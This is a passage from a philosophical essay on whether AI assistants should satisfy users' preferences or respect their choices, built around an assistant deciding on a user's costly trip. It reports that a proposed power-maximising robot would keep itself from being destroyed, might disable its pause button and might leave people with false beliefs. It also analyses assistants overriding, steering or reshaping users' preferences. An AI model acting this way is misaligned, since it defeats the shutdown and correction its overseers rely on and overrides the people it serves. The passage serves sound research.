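A defender of the preference target can agree that the assistant should book Dana's year abroad, but deny that this requires a separate duty to defer to her. On this view, her wish to run her own life is one of the preferences the assistant already aims to satisfy, so it counts as a reason not to block the trip.

### Russell and the shoelaces

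Russell takes this view. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the first principle of his book *Human Compatible* (2019), that a machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences. In an 80,000 Hours interview about the book, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he compares this principle with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Russell thinks Asimov's third law, which requires a robot to protect its own existence, is unnecessary because a machine that serves people will keep itself in working order for their sake.

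He treats autonomy the same way. In the long run, he says, people don't want to depend on machines so much that they lose their own abilities, so a machine that served their preferences would sometimes refuse to help, for example with tying shoelaces, as parents do when it is time for a child to learn.

This example partly undermines his argument. Someone asks the machine to tie her laces, and it refuses in order to preserve an ability she would want to keep. A choice-respecting AI might encourage her to practise, but it would tie the laces. Wanting autonomy can mean wanting to make a particular decision or wanting to remain able to make decisions, and a machine that serves the second wish can have a reason to override the first.

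### What Dana's wish to decide can outweigh

In the earlier calculation, the trip was worth +4 by Dana's present preferences and −9 by the ones she will have at 40, so overriding her gained 5. Suppose she also values making the decision herself at 3. Overriding her still gains 2, and the assistant blocks the trip. If she values deciding at 6, overriding her loses 1, and the assistant books the flights. But if the assistant now predicts that she will rate the trip at −12 at 40, overriding her gains 8, or 2 after subtracting the 6 for deciding herself. The assistant blocks the trip again, although she cares about deciding as much as before.

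The same cost raises the confidence that the assistant needs. If Dana values deciding at D, the threshold for overriding her rises from the earlier L / (G + L) to

(L + D) / (G + L),

where G is still the gain from a correct override and L the loss from a mistaken one. With both at 10 and D at 4, the assistant needs to be more than 70% sure instead of more than 50%. Once D reaches G, no amount of confidence is enough. So the wish to decide does protect people, but it protects them best in small matters, where the assistant had little to gain by interfering.

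A defender could reply that people care more about making their own decisions when the matter is important. If D always stayed above G, the assistant would never override anyone. But D depends on how much the matter means to Dana, while G depends on how wrong the assistant thinks she is. Her wish to decide for herself how to spend a year of her life may be just as strong whether the assistant forecasts mild regret or misery. For D to exceed every possible G, she would have to value making her own decisions more than anything she could lose by making them. Few people do, and those who don't can still object to being overridden.

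The assistant may also find a method that Dana minds less. Suppose her dislike of having her trip blocked is 6, but her dislike of having her choice steered, for example by a list that puts the short trips first, is only 2. If steering works 60% of the time, its expected value is 0.6 × 5 − 2 = 1, so the assistant steers her. She might object to steering as strongly as to blocking, and Wright considers a patient who does. Wright complains that a preference-satisfying AI would still value the patient's choice only as a means to her overall good. That seems too strong if her wish to decide is one of the things the AI maximises, because the wish then counts for its own sake, though the AI would still trade it away for enough of something else.

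### People who don't mind

In an online discussion among alignment researchers, one participant gave a version of the defender's reply, arguing that an AI that had learned someone's values correctly would respect her autonomy to the extent that she valued it. The participant then asked why an AI should impose autonomy on someone who didn't value it.

The researcher whose proposal they were discussing replied that the same question applies to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction. An AI that perfectly understood what people want would accept correction whenever they wanted it to. Designers still have reason to build corrigibility in separately, in case the AI has learned the wrong values. Respect for autonomy could provide similar insurance. It would stop an AI from granting a request in a way the person never understood, and from changing her preferences to make them easier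 to satisfy, since that usually involves fooling her. The researcher conceded that if the AI had learned people's values well enough, the separate commitment would only make things worse, but said people could drop it once they trusted the system.

The participant pointed out that people want a corrigible AI only because it helps them get other things, but probably want autonomy partly for itself. An AI that learned people's values would therefore learn that they want autonomy too. They agreed in the end that the case for building in respect for autonomy separately rests on the chance that this learning fails. The case for a standing rule to follow Dana's decisions is similar, and it also weakens as assistants get more accurate.

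Another answer doesn't depend on error. Suppose Dana's brother Tom has picked a pension fund, though he doesn't care whether he or somebody else picks it. His assistant knows of a slightly better fund and knows he wouldn't mind a switch. A preference-satisfying AI switches him without asking, while a choice-respecting AI leaves his money where he put it. Leaving it there hardly imposes autonomy on him, because he can simply tell the assistant to choose, and it will then be following his choice. Forcing him to decide when he has asked not to would impose autonomy, as Russell's machine does with the shoelaces.

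Living with machines can also make people stop caring about deciding. In the interview, Russell describes E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little with any purpose. He regards such a future as a disaster. He also suspects that people work to become competent mostly because they have had to, and that this culture might decay rapidly once machines removed the need. People might then stop wanting to decide things for themselves, and the first principle would give machines less reason to leave decisions to them. To call that outcome a disaster, someone has to judge it by preferences that people no longer have, or by something other than preferences.

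An assistant could speed up the change. Suppose Dana minds being overruled at 6, and the assistant expects to face many decisions like the one about the trip. While she minds that much, it does best by leaving her alone, which scores 0 each time. If it takes over small chores until she minds being overruled at only 1, it can gain 5 − 1 = 4 from each override. The result is different if the assistant credits Dana with +6 when she decides instead of charging −6 when she doesn't. It then scores 6 by leaving her alone, but only 5, by overriding her, if she has come to value deciding at 1. It would do better still by making her care about deciding even more. So, as in the case where travel would change her preferences, the answer depends on where the designers set the zero point. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the general problem among the open problems for Russell's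 approach: how to keep AI systems from having an incentive to change preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

### Maximising autonomy itself

Designers could treat autonomy as good in itself, regardless of how much Dana values deciding, and have the AI produce as much of it as possible. Philosophers call this promoting a value, as opposed to honouring it, which means acting in line with the value oneself even if less of it results overall.

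The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends a promoting view in *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences*. He argues that valuing autonomy is no reason to give up consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, because a consequentialist can change which results count. He would defer to people's own ultimate preferences instead of a theory of what is good for them, and to their right to choose imprudently, for instance by putting a weak present preference ahead of a strong future one. But he would ignore preferences about other people's lives. His example is a young man who wants to leave a traditional religious community while everyone else in it wants him to stay. Their wishes don't count, even if they come from love. If a curse would kill the others as soon as he left, their wish not to die would count, because it concerns their own lives.

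This account protects Dana's choice more than Russell's did. Her wish for the trip is weak and her later regret will be strong, but the choice is about her own life, so the account favours booking the flights however bad the forecast is. It would still favour booking them if her mother would pay anything to keep her at home.

Trade-offs return when one person's choice stands in the way of other people's. Chappell considers someone who can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Many people say respect for autonomy forbids this, since the man should decide what happens to his body. Chappell thinks maximising autonomy favours the push, because five people rather than one then get the future they want. In a milder case, Dana and five cousins share an assistant, and their grandfather will forbid all five cousins' plans unless the assistant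 cancels Dana's trip. An assistant that promotes autonomy cancels the trip, while one that honours Dana's choice goes ahead with it and treats the grandfather as responsible for what he does. Cancelling wouldn't be paternalism, because it isn't for Dana's good, but it shows that maximising total autonomy gives each person's choice only limited protection.

### Counting options

Chappell's approach still requires knowing what people prefer. Others have tried to measure people's freedom without knowing their preferences, by looking at what they are able to do.

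Robert Sugden, one of the economists who doubt that people have hidden "true" preferences, proposed an opportunity criterion. Under this criterion, a larger set of options is better for a person if it contains everything in the smaller set, regardless of what she would pick or whether she would later regret it. If the assistant blocks Dana's trip to Lisbon, it removes an option and adds none, so the criterion counts against blocking. The criterion doesn't rank two sets when neither contains the other, so it couldn't justify cancelling Lisbon and offering Rome and Athens instead, even though Dana would have more options. Sugden was thinking about markets and public policy, and the criterion gives little guidance to an assistant that has to decide which of a thousand trips to suggest.

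The result also depends on when the options are compared. Tonight, Dana can travel or save if she is not blocked, but can only save if she is. At 40, she may have more options if she was blocked, because she will still have the $40,000. Sugden avoids this problem by treating a person as responsible for her whole life, including later limits that result from her earlier choices.

Numerical measures go further, because they can rank any two situations. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment:

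E = max I(a; s′)

Here a is the person's action, s′ is the state of the world that follows, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much one learns about the resulting state by knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If Dana has eight buttons and each reliably takes her to a different city, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If all eight take her to the same city, it is 0.

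Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used this idea to build assistants that help people without guessing their goals. An assistant that guesses wrong may get in the way, while one that increases a person's empowerment makes it easier for her to reach whatever goal she has. Because empowerment is hard to compute, they approximated it with a measure of how widely the final states spread out when the person acts at random. To their knowledge, theirs was the first method to use empowerment successfully with real human users. As they expected, it did not outperform an assistant that already knew the person's goal.

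In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) estimated empowerment using learned representations of states. They note that flipping the sign of the objective is trivial and would produce a system that leaves people with as little control as possible. They also warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations may raise its score without helping anyone.

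Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says that even a machine that knows nothing about human preferences will take "empowering" actions that give people more to choose from. Russell attributes this to the machine's ignorance, so once it has learned that Dana wants only two of her eight cities, it has little reason to protect the other six, whereas an AI whose goal is empowerment has to keep all eight open.

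### Measuring human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on goals. For each goal g that a person might have, let V(g) be the probability that she would reach it if she tried, given her mistakes and other people's behaviour. Her power is

W = log₂ X, where X = Σ V(g)^ζ,

and ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives X = 2. A choice between two coin tosses, which can each land on two outcomes, gives X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1. The first is worth 1 bit of power and the second 0. The AI doesn't try to find out which goals the person actually has.

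Because mistakes lower V, the AI won't always offer as many options as it can. If each option serves a different goal, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. With ζ = 2, someone with β = 3 gets about 19 options, and someone with β = 1 gets 2. An assistant that thought Dana was careless would show her a very short list in order to increase her power.

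The measure combines people by adding up 1/X for everyone, and a larger total is worse. No gain to someone who already had at least two options can then make up for taking away another person's last choice between two things. Options are easier to trade between people who have many. If two people have the same large number of options, a gain of two options for one outweighs the loss of one option for the other. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) reworks the measure from explicit axioms, one of which requires that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who is equally powerful. The paper is theoretical and leaves testing to a companion paper.

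The 2025 paper reports one experiment, in a small grid world where a locked door separates a simulated human from a green square. The robot didn't know that she wanted to reach the square, and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is a good demonstration that a robot can help someone without inferring her goal. But in this grid world, opening up options also served her goal. The experiment had only one human, so it didn't test the protection for people with few options, and she never wanted anything that would have reduced her options later.

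### When the promoter blocks the choice

Many important choices, such as taking a vow, having a child or spending all your savings, close off other options, and a vow is meant to. Myers and colleagues name this as perhaps the main risk of their approach, since maximising empowerment may conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits her capacity to pursue others. A similar problem appears when a person and an autopilot fly together. An autopilot that gives too much weight to keeping options open will hover even when the pilot is trying to land.

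A simplified version of the human-power measure shows what happens to Dana. With one person, each period scores −1/X, and I leave out discounting and the extra penalty that the full measure puts on uneven power over time. Before she asks for anything, the assistant is deciding whether to make "spend everything on travel" available. With the option, she has two goals within reach tonight, travelling and saving, which scores −1/2. Without it she has one, which scores −1. In each of the next five years, she can reach eight goals if she still has the money (−1/8 a year) and two if she has spent it (−1/2 a year). The totals are:

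| | She keeps the money | She spends it |
|---|---|---|
| Option available | −1.125 | −3 |
| Option withheld | −1.625 | not possible |

Let q be the chance that she would use the option. Offering it scores −1.125 − 1.875q on average, which beats the −1.625 for withholding it only if q is below about 27%. So the assistant gives her the option only if she is unlikely to use it. Heitzig and Potham reach the same result for dangerous items. Their robot would provide the means of self-harm only if it thought the person sufficiently rational and very unlikely to use them.

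The calculation doesn't include whether Dana will regret the trip at 40. The assistant would reach the same answer if she were going to look back on it as the best year of her life, because it counts what she could do with the money, not what she wants to do with it. In that case, a preference-satisfying AI with an accurate forecast would book her flights. The AI designed to increase people's power instead overrides a choice she would endorse both when she makes it and in hindsight.

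Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to obey commands eventually, since a command that it never obeyed wouldn't give the person a choice. Before an irreversible action, it would ask her to confirm. In a minimal model with a 10% human error rate, it asks twice. It asks because this catches mistakes and keeps the decision open for longer, which counts as power under their measure. In that model, the robot put no weight on her power at later steps, so the result doesn't show that it would obey a command that removed many of her later options.

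Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot, given a pause button and a destroy button, would generally enable only the pause button, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone again. If it estimated that it was very helpful, it might disable the pause button as well. It might also let people hold false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them coordinate worse. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for such deception and call for independent attempts to break the approach. They also say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase aggregate human power. This concedes the objection of someone who wants her choices respected, because it treats a gain in aggregate power as a possible justification for overriding them.

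Better numbers wouldn't remove the conflict, because these measures depend on how many goals a person can reach and how reliably, not on which goals they are. If the assistant cancels the trip Dana asked for and finds her two alternatives that are just as reachable, her measured power goes up. She may reasonably think it has overruled her and then offered her compensation.

### Is an absolute bar any better?

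Promoters can answer that a flat ban on such trades is hard to justify too. Chappell argues that nothing in the value of autonomy explains why interfering should be worse than failing to prevent interference. The man on the footbridge doesn't want anyone to use his body to stop the trolley, and the five people on the track don't want it to hit them. Chappell asks why, if consent matters so much, we need the man's consent to push him but not the five's consent to let them die. Someone could reply that pushing is an act and standing by isn't, but that doesn't show that autonomy itself makes the difference important.

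The same challenge arises within a single person's life. Suppose a ten-minute hold on Dana's transfer would stop her from losing control of her finances for ten years, but she refuses it after hearing the warning. If what matters is her control over her own affairs, a rule that protects it for ten minutes but lets her lose it for ten years seems strange.

Uncertainty makes an absolute bar on overriding people's choices hard even to state. Any assistant that acts on instructions will sometimes misunderstand them and do something the person decided against. A rule that it must never run that risk would stop it from acting at all. If its designers instead allow a 1% risk but not a 10% one, they are weighing the risk of overriding someone against the value of useful help, which is the kind of trade the bar was supposed to rule out.

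These are good arguments against an absolute bar, but they are weaker as a defence of overriding Dana for her own good. On the footbridge, some people gain while another man loses, and none of them can decide for the others. Dana bears the downsides of her own trip and has already weighed them against the benefits. The assistant would not neglect anyone else's claim by going along with her. She may have weighed them badly, but Chappell's account supports deferring to imprudent choices too.

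So Chappell's promoter and Heitzig and Potham's disagree about Dana, although both maximise something that could be called autonomy. Chappell's counts people getting to live as they choose, and Heitzig and Potham's counts how much people could still do. Designers who want the first result can write it into the objective, but maximising alone doesn't provide it. They have to decide beforehand that Dana's choice settles which outcome is better in her own affairs, so that nothing else about her own good can count against it.

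Chappell still thinks there is a strong practical case for rights that stop others from killing people or using their bodies without permission, because such rights tend to have the best results. A promoter of autonomy might accept a firm rule against overriding users for similar reasons, and so program an assistant the same way as someone who honours choices would. The two would disagree only if it became clear that breaking the rule would leave people with more autonomy overall.

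## What does respecting a choice require beyond giving it weight?

Suppose Dana's assistant weighs the case for and against her year abroad, gives a lot of weight to her wish to decide for herself, and finds that booking the flights scores best. It tells her that it has decided to let her go. Dana gets the trip she asked for, partly because she asked for it, but she could still object that the assistant made a decision that was hers to make. If she is right, a choice-respecting AI has to do something other than give her choice a lot of weight.

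### Bob and Carl

*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) compares two hospital patients who need surgery to fit a feeding tube and refuse it. Bob understands the risks and benefits and doesn't think the operation is worth it. Carl is confused about where he is, believes his doctor is conspiring against him, and has never been competent to decide about his treatment, so a surrogate decides for him. The surrogate may conclude that forcing surgery on Carl would do more harm than good, or that it is good for him to shape his own life as far as he can. If Carl's wish outweighs everything else she considers, Groll calls his will "substantially decisive". Groll calls Bob's will "structurally decisive" because it works like an order that only Bob may give, and it makes whether the tube would be good for him irrelevant to what his doctor should do.

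Bob and Carl both go without the tube because they don't want it. To show how the cases differ, Groll imagines Bob's doctor treating him as the surrogate treats Carl. She weighs his wish along with his other interests, then tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob replies, "It was not your decision to make!" Dana could make the same objection to her assistant.

Groll also compares orders with testimony. It makes no sense to tell someone, "I know your claim is false, but your making it gives me a reason to believe it," but it does make sense to say, "I know that doing what you demand will do no good, but your demand gives me a reason to do it." The robots in the off-switch models treated what people said as testimony about their preferences, so an assistant that was sure enough of its plan would go ahead even if Dana refused. If her refusal had been an order,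 it would have bound the assistant even without changing its beliefs.

Groll defines paternalism as acting for a person's good without treating that person's will as structurally decisive. This covers some cases in which there is no choice to override, as when Sabina secretly pays off the debts of her friend Ernest, who has never considered the possibility and would be upset to find out. An assistant that bought Dana's flights before she had mentioned a trip would be doing something similar, even if it correctly predicted that she would say yes.

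### Leaving her good out of the sum

The commitment that a choice-respecting AI adds can now be stated more exactly. Once Dana has decided something about her own affairs, the assistant doesn't count her own good as a reason for acting against the decision. Let G be how much better off she would be if the assistant overrode her, T the strength of any other reasons for overriding her (such as that some of the money belongs to her brother), and D the weight of her choice. Then an assistant that gives her choice weight overrides her when

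G + T > D,

while one that treats her choice as settling the matter overrides her only when

T > D.

With the earlier figures, the weighing assistant booked the trip when the gain from overriding Dana was 5 and blocked it when the gain was 8. If all the money is hers and T is 0, the other assistant books the trip in both cases, though it can still use G to decide how clearly to warn her.

The philosopher Joseph Raz called this kind of reason an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, explains it with Raz's example of Ann, a banker who has to decide about an investment after an exhausting day. Her tiredness doesn't make the investment better or worse, but it gives her a reason not to act on her own assessment of it. Exclusionary reasons can also be selective. Another of Raz's characters, Colin, promises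 his wife that he will decide about their son's education only on the basis of the son's interests. The promise excludes Colin's own convenience as a reason, but not justice to other people.

Groll acknowledges his debt to Raz, and van Oosterum finds the same structure in David Enoch's work. Suppose a friend asks to borrow money that you are sure he will spend on something bad for him, such as drugs. Enoch sees nothing wrong with believing this, but he thinks it is wrong to act on the belief by refusing him the money for his own good. Similarly, the assistant can forecast Dana's regret, however accurately, so long as it doesn't treat the forecast as permission to stop her.

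The reason for refusing a request therefore matters as well as the refusal itself. Groll thinks Bob can refuse surgery but can't necessarily demand it, because a doctor may have other reasons to say no. But Bob can demand that the doctor not turn him down solely for his own good. An assistant wrongs Dana in this way if it won't book her flight because she would be happier at home, but not if it won't book it because the airline is under sanctions.

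### Can the exclusion have limits?

Van Oosterum argues that this strategy faces a dilemma. If a person's choice always excludes her own good as a reason to interfere, nobody may ever stop a competent adult for her own sake, however much is at stake. He adapts a case from Richard Arneson about a competent young man who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, such as losing a job he coveted, and who knows he will probably change his mind. Van Oosterum thinks it is justified to stop him. But if a large enough benefit can outweigh the exclusion, the choice is just another reason to be weighed, and calling it exclusionary adds nothing.

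Defenders can try to limit what the exclusion covers. Van Oosterum considers a list of goods that a choice can't exclude, a threshold of pain or loss above which the exclusion lapses, and a rule that the exclusion protects only informed desires. He finds the threshold more plausible than the list but thinks any particular level would be arbitrary. A threshold set by someone else also fits badly with the idea that a person should decide for herself how much pain to accept.

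These objections are less serious for someone designing an assistant. A speed limit is somewhat arbitrary too, and Dana could help set the threshold. A limited exclusion also behaves differently from weighing. If it lapses only when her life is in danger, the size of her predicted regret makes no difference below that threshold, whereas the weighing assistant changed its decision when the predicted gain rose from 5 to 8. The limited exclusion would also protect her brother Tom's choice of pension fund, even though he doesn't mind who picks it. And it still leaves unexplained why Dana's good should count for nothing just below the threshold and a great deal just above it.

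Van Oosterum prefers to weigh the reasons, but with more care about what affects their weight. He borrows the idea of modifiers, facts that strengthen or weaken a reason without being reasons themselves. If someone needs help, you have a reason to help, and being the only person nearby makes that reason stronger. Similarly, the case for interfering is stronger when more good is at stake, and the case against is stronger when the choice matters more to the person. The young man's choice matters little even to him and could deprive him of the rest of a good life, so the case for interfering is stronger. In most other cases the case against would be stronger, which is how van Oosterum explains why paternalism is usually wrong.

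Enoch objected to an earlier draft of van Oosterum's paper that someone who weighs the reasons at all may already be ignoring that the matter is none of their business. Van Oosterum replies that some uses of autonomy are more valuable than others, and that we feel most strongly that a choice is none of our business when it is a valuable use of autonomy, as when someone refuses treatment on religious grounds. But then Dana's assistant would have to judge how worthwhile her reasons for travelling are before it knew how much weight to give her decision, and she could object to that as Bob objected to his doctor.

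### Having the say and living by one's own values

People often appeal to autonomy both to ask that a choice be respected and to save someone from a choice that isn't really hers. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains this by distinguishing sovereignty, which is having the last word on a matter, from non-alienation, which is living in line with one's own deep commitments.

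In Enoch's example of sovereignty, his daughter worries about his health and won't pass him the salt. He says that he understands the risk, that it is his body, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, though salt has nothing to do with his deepest values.

Enoch illustrates non-alienation with two patients who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist whose religion is central to how she sees herself, and the other is terrified of needles and would gladly be rid of the fear. Both may want equally strongly to avoid the transfusion, but Enoch thinks it is worse to give it to the Christian Scientist because it also attacks who she is. If both are unconscious, the transfusion seems acceptable for the patient who fears needles but still troubling for the Christian Scientist.

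Each concern supports one of the two AI targets. An assistant that lets Dana's decision stand protects her sovereignty. One that works out and acts on her considered preferences can claim to protect her from alienation, for instance if her ten years of saving express what she cares about and the trip is a passing impulse. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) accepts that overriding a weak-willed person's choice may bring her life closer to her deep commitments, but he says it would still violate her sovereignty.

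The claim that Dana would choose three months if she were calm and informed is about hypothetical consent, the agreement someone would give under other conditions. Philosophers have doubted that this could justify anything, just as water you would have had doesn't quench your thirst. Another worry is that whatever reasons would lead a person to consent already provide the justification, so the hypothetical consent adds nothing. Enoch answers that a doctor who withholds the transfusion does so because the patient is committed to Christian Science, not because the doctor believes in it. A different religion with the same rule would count just as much.

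For Enoch, hypothetical consent can sometimes protect someone from alienation, but it can't satisfy their claim to sovereignty. Suppose a composer seems to have written a wrong note. If she is away, someone who corrects it may be respecting her authority over the score. If she is there and insists that the note is right, changing it might still serve her deeper musical aims, but it wouldn't respect her authority. Likewise, if a bill falls due while Dana is on a plane, the assistant can reasonably pay it because she would want it to. Once she has landed and said not to pay, what she would have wanted no longer justifies paying.

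Non-alienation supports only some versions of the preference target. Enoch stipulates that his Christian Scientist would give up her religion if she were fully rational, and he still thinks a transfusion would be an assault on her. An AI serving what Harsanyi called her true preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly, might order the transfusion, which would override her choice and alienate her from her deep commitments. To protect her from alienation, an assistant would have to correct only the impulses she disowns and leave her deep commitments in place, including the mistaken ones.

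Enoch leaves open whether either concern, having a say or living by one's own values, depends on the other. If having a say matters only because it usually helps people live by their own values, then Dana could hardly complain about an AI that arranged such a life for her without consulting her. One of Enoch's own examples counts against that view. A dictatorship that ruled in perfect accord with its subjects' deep commitments would still be a dictatorship, because they would have no say.

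### Is it an insult to be overridden?

Another explanation is that paternalism is wrong because of the attitude behind it. In Groll's example, Eleanor runs a company and bans trans fats from its cafeteria for her employees' good, although they all oppose the ban. Many people would accept the same ban if she wanted to cut costs. Zella, another employer, bans trans fats for her employees' good because they have asked her to, and nobody minds, though she doesn't think she needs their permission. Groll suggests that Eleanor does wrong by acting on the belief that her employees are failing to use the good judgment they have.

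Seana Shiffrin says that substituting one's own judgement for another person's in this way is an intrusion and an insult. Jonathan Quong thinks it is wrong because it involves a negative judgement about the person's abilities. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, builds on both and distinguishes three abilities that someone can interfere with: recognition, which is seeing that an option is worth considering; discrimination, which is choosing among those options; and satisfaction, which is carrying out the choice.

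Cholbi gives the example of a recovered alcoholic who wants to keep her adult child from drinking. She could hide from him that alcohol exists, exaggerate its dangers, or lie to him about an invitation to a bar. Cholbi thinks hiding it needs the strongest justification, because it shapes all the child's later choices, and lying about the invitation needs the weakest. The equivalents for Dana's assistant would be never mentioning long trips, making them sound worse than they are, and blocking her card. So on Cholbi's view, keeping an idea from occurring to Dana may wrong her more seriously than visibly blocking her card, although she is much less likely to complain about it.

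On Cholbi's account, a paternalistic act can insult someone without contempt, so the account can apply to software that feels none. He compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can commit without meaning to, and he measures the wrong by the mistrust an act shows, whatever the person doing it feels. An assistant that freezes Dana's money because it estimates that she misjudges one decision in five has acted on mistrust in his sense.

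The objection that mistrust may be justified, which Cholbi associates with Sarah Conly and other defenders of paternalism, is harder to answer. People often choose badly, and if the assistant's record is better than Dana's, its low opinion of her judgment is accurate. Few chess players feel insulted when a program finds a better move. Cholbi replies that respect means honouring the boundary between one agent and another, and assuming that other people have adequate reasons for their ends. He also holds that paternalism is insulting because it intrudes, not the other way round. But his reply then rests mainly on the boundary. If an assistant's judgment is known to be better, Dana's remaining objection is that it takes over a decision that is hers, which is a complaint about sovereignty.

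*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* challenges Cholbi's ranking of the three abilities. If the son becomes an alcoholic, he may be so different in fifty years that harming his later self resembles harming somebody else. Hiding alcohol from him might then not be wrong, even though it interferes with the most basic ability. In another case, a Jehovah's Witness is given a transfusion she doesn't need to survive, after being hypnotised either so that the thought of transfusions never occurs to her or so that she can't move. According to the paper, the paralysis is at least as repellent, though Cholbi's account ranks it as the lesser wrong. The paper suggests that the strength of the reason against interfering should also depend on how important the end is to the person and on the harm to her later self.

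Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, argues that going along with someone's apparent choices doesn't always express respect either. For some people with profound cognitive disabilities, having a guardian decide may show more respect than an arrangement that treats the decision as their own. The insult account therefore can't justify having an AI defer to everyone.

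### Rights over outcomes and rights over acts

The earlier attempts to maximise autonomy had the AI rank outcomes and pick the best. A person's choice could also enter that ranking by settling which of two outcomes is better, at least when they differ only in that person's own affairs. Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that when two or more people's choices count in this way, the ranking can conflict with the principle that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it.

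Sen imagined two men and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Mr. A, a prude, would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than expose Mr. B to it. Mr. B would most like Mr. A to read it, because he enjoys the thought of a prude having to. He would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. Suppose an assistant controls the book and ranks the three outcomes by two rules. The first is that each man's preference decides the ranking between his reading the book and nobody reading it. The second is that if both men prefer one outcome to another, it ranks higher.

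| Comparison | What settles it | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A reads it, or nobody does | A's preference | Nobody reads it |
| B reads it, or nobody does | B's preference | B reads it |
| A reads it, or B does | Both prefer that A reads it | A reads it |

So nobody reading it is better than A reading it, A reading it is better than B reading it, and B reading it is better than nobody reading it. These rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome the assistant picks, its rules rank another above it. Sen proved that no method of ranking can satisfy both rules for every possible set of preferences.

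Chappell's proposal to ignore preferences about other people's lives would break the cycle, because the agreement that A should read the book depends on each man's preference about what the other reads. Robert Nozick gave a different reply in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that rights are not a way of ranking outcomes. When people exercise their rights, their choices fix some features of the world, and any ranking then applies only to the features left open.

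Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura (1992) developed this idea in *Individual Rights Revisited* using game forms. A game form lists the acts open to each person and the outcome of every combination, without mentioning preferences. In one of their examples, two people each choose between a white and a blue shirt without knowing what the other will wear. The first would most like them both to wear white, but least wants to be in white beside someone in blue, so he wears blue. The other wears white. The first man would now rather be in white, and the two outcomes differ only in his own shirt, so on Sen's account his right has been violated, even though he chose the shirt himself and nobody interfered.

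If each man simply decides whether to read the book, B reads it and A doesn't. This involves no cycle, yet both men would have preferred A to read it instead. This reply therefore removes the contradiction, but letting people choose still conflicts with giving everyone what they prefer. The men could agree that A will read the book if B won't. A choice-respecting assistant could help them reach that agreement, but it couldn't make A read the book merely because the result would please them both.

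For Dana, a game form would remove "cancel the trip" from the assistant's options instead of giving it a low score. Outsiders can check a rule about acts more easily than a rule about reasons, because records show whether the assistant cancelled anything. But a rule against cancelling would also stop the assistant from cancelling flights that a thief had bought with Dana's card. A rule against cancelling for Dana's own good would allow that without an exception, but someone would have to establish why the assistant acted. Designers could combine the two by forbidding a short list of acts and stating which reasons permit exceptions.

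### Is either target neutral?

Denying that anything is objectively valuable doesn't avoid these disputes. Even if there is no fact about whether travel is better than savings, it doesn't follow that an AI should give people what they want. A designer who adopts that goal anyway still has to decide what counts as what Dana wants. Tonight she tells the assistant to book a year of travel, on reflection she might want three months, and at 40 she will want the money. These are all facts about her attitudes, but they don't determine which attitude the assistant should follow.

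Enoch thinks we may move from people's actual responses to the ones they would have in better conditions only if our reason for doing so fits our original reason for caring about their responses. If a designer appeals to Dana's actual wants on the grounds that there is no further standard, it is hard to see why the designer should prefer the wants of an imagined Dana who is calm and well informed. The designer could say that Dana herself wants to avoid mistakes. That may well be true, but Dana also wants people to do what she says.

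Asking Dana which target she would like doesn't settle the question either. The designer must go by either what she says tonight, which already treats her present choice as authoritative, or what she would say after careful thought, which already gives priority to her considered preferences. Many people would probably give the same answer both times, and the designer could then go ahead without settling the question. When the answers differ, the designer has to choose which one to follow.

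Respecting choices isn't neutral either. An AI that respects Dana's choice can be neutral between travel and savings, but it assumes that she should decide between them, and that having the say is important enough to justify a result she will regret. It gives her 40-year-old self no standing in a decision that will affect her. It also needs a way to tell which matters are hers to decide, and her instruction can't provide one.

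### The case for rejecting the commitment

Some philosophers think the commitment isn't justified. Van Oosterum cites Jason Hanna, who defends paternalism and holds that promoting someone's good is always a valid reason for acting, though other reasons can outweigh it. Hanna's view fits ordinary thinking about advice, since everyone agrees that Dana's future regret is a good reason to warn her. It is odd for the same regret to count for nothing when the warning fails and the assistant could still prevent it.

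Groll asks why a competent person's capacity for good judgment should make it wrong to step in when she isn't using it and is about to make a poor choice about her own well-being. He calls this a hard question and says that answering it would require an account of what makes autonomy valuable. He also leaves open whether people's authority over their own lives ultimately rests on the good it does them. Mill and Raz thought something like this, while Joel Feinberg and Stephen Darwall rejected it. If Mill and Raz are right, the case for deference weakens as assistants get better at promoting people's good. If authority is more basic than that, its defenders may have few arguments to offer someone who doesn't already accept it. Enoch makes a similar concession about consent, which he thinks may be so morally basic that any explanation of it will be fairly thin.

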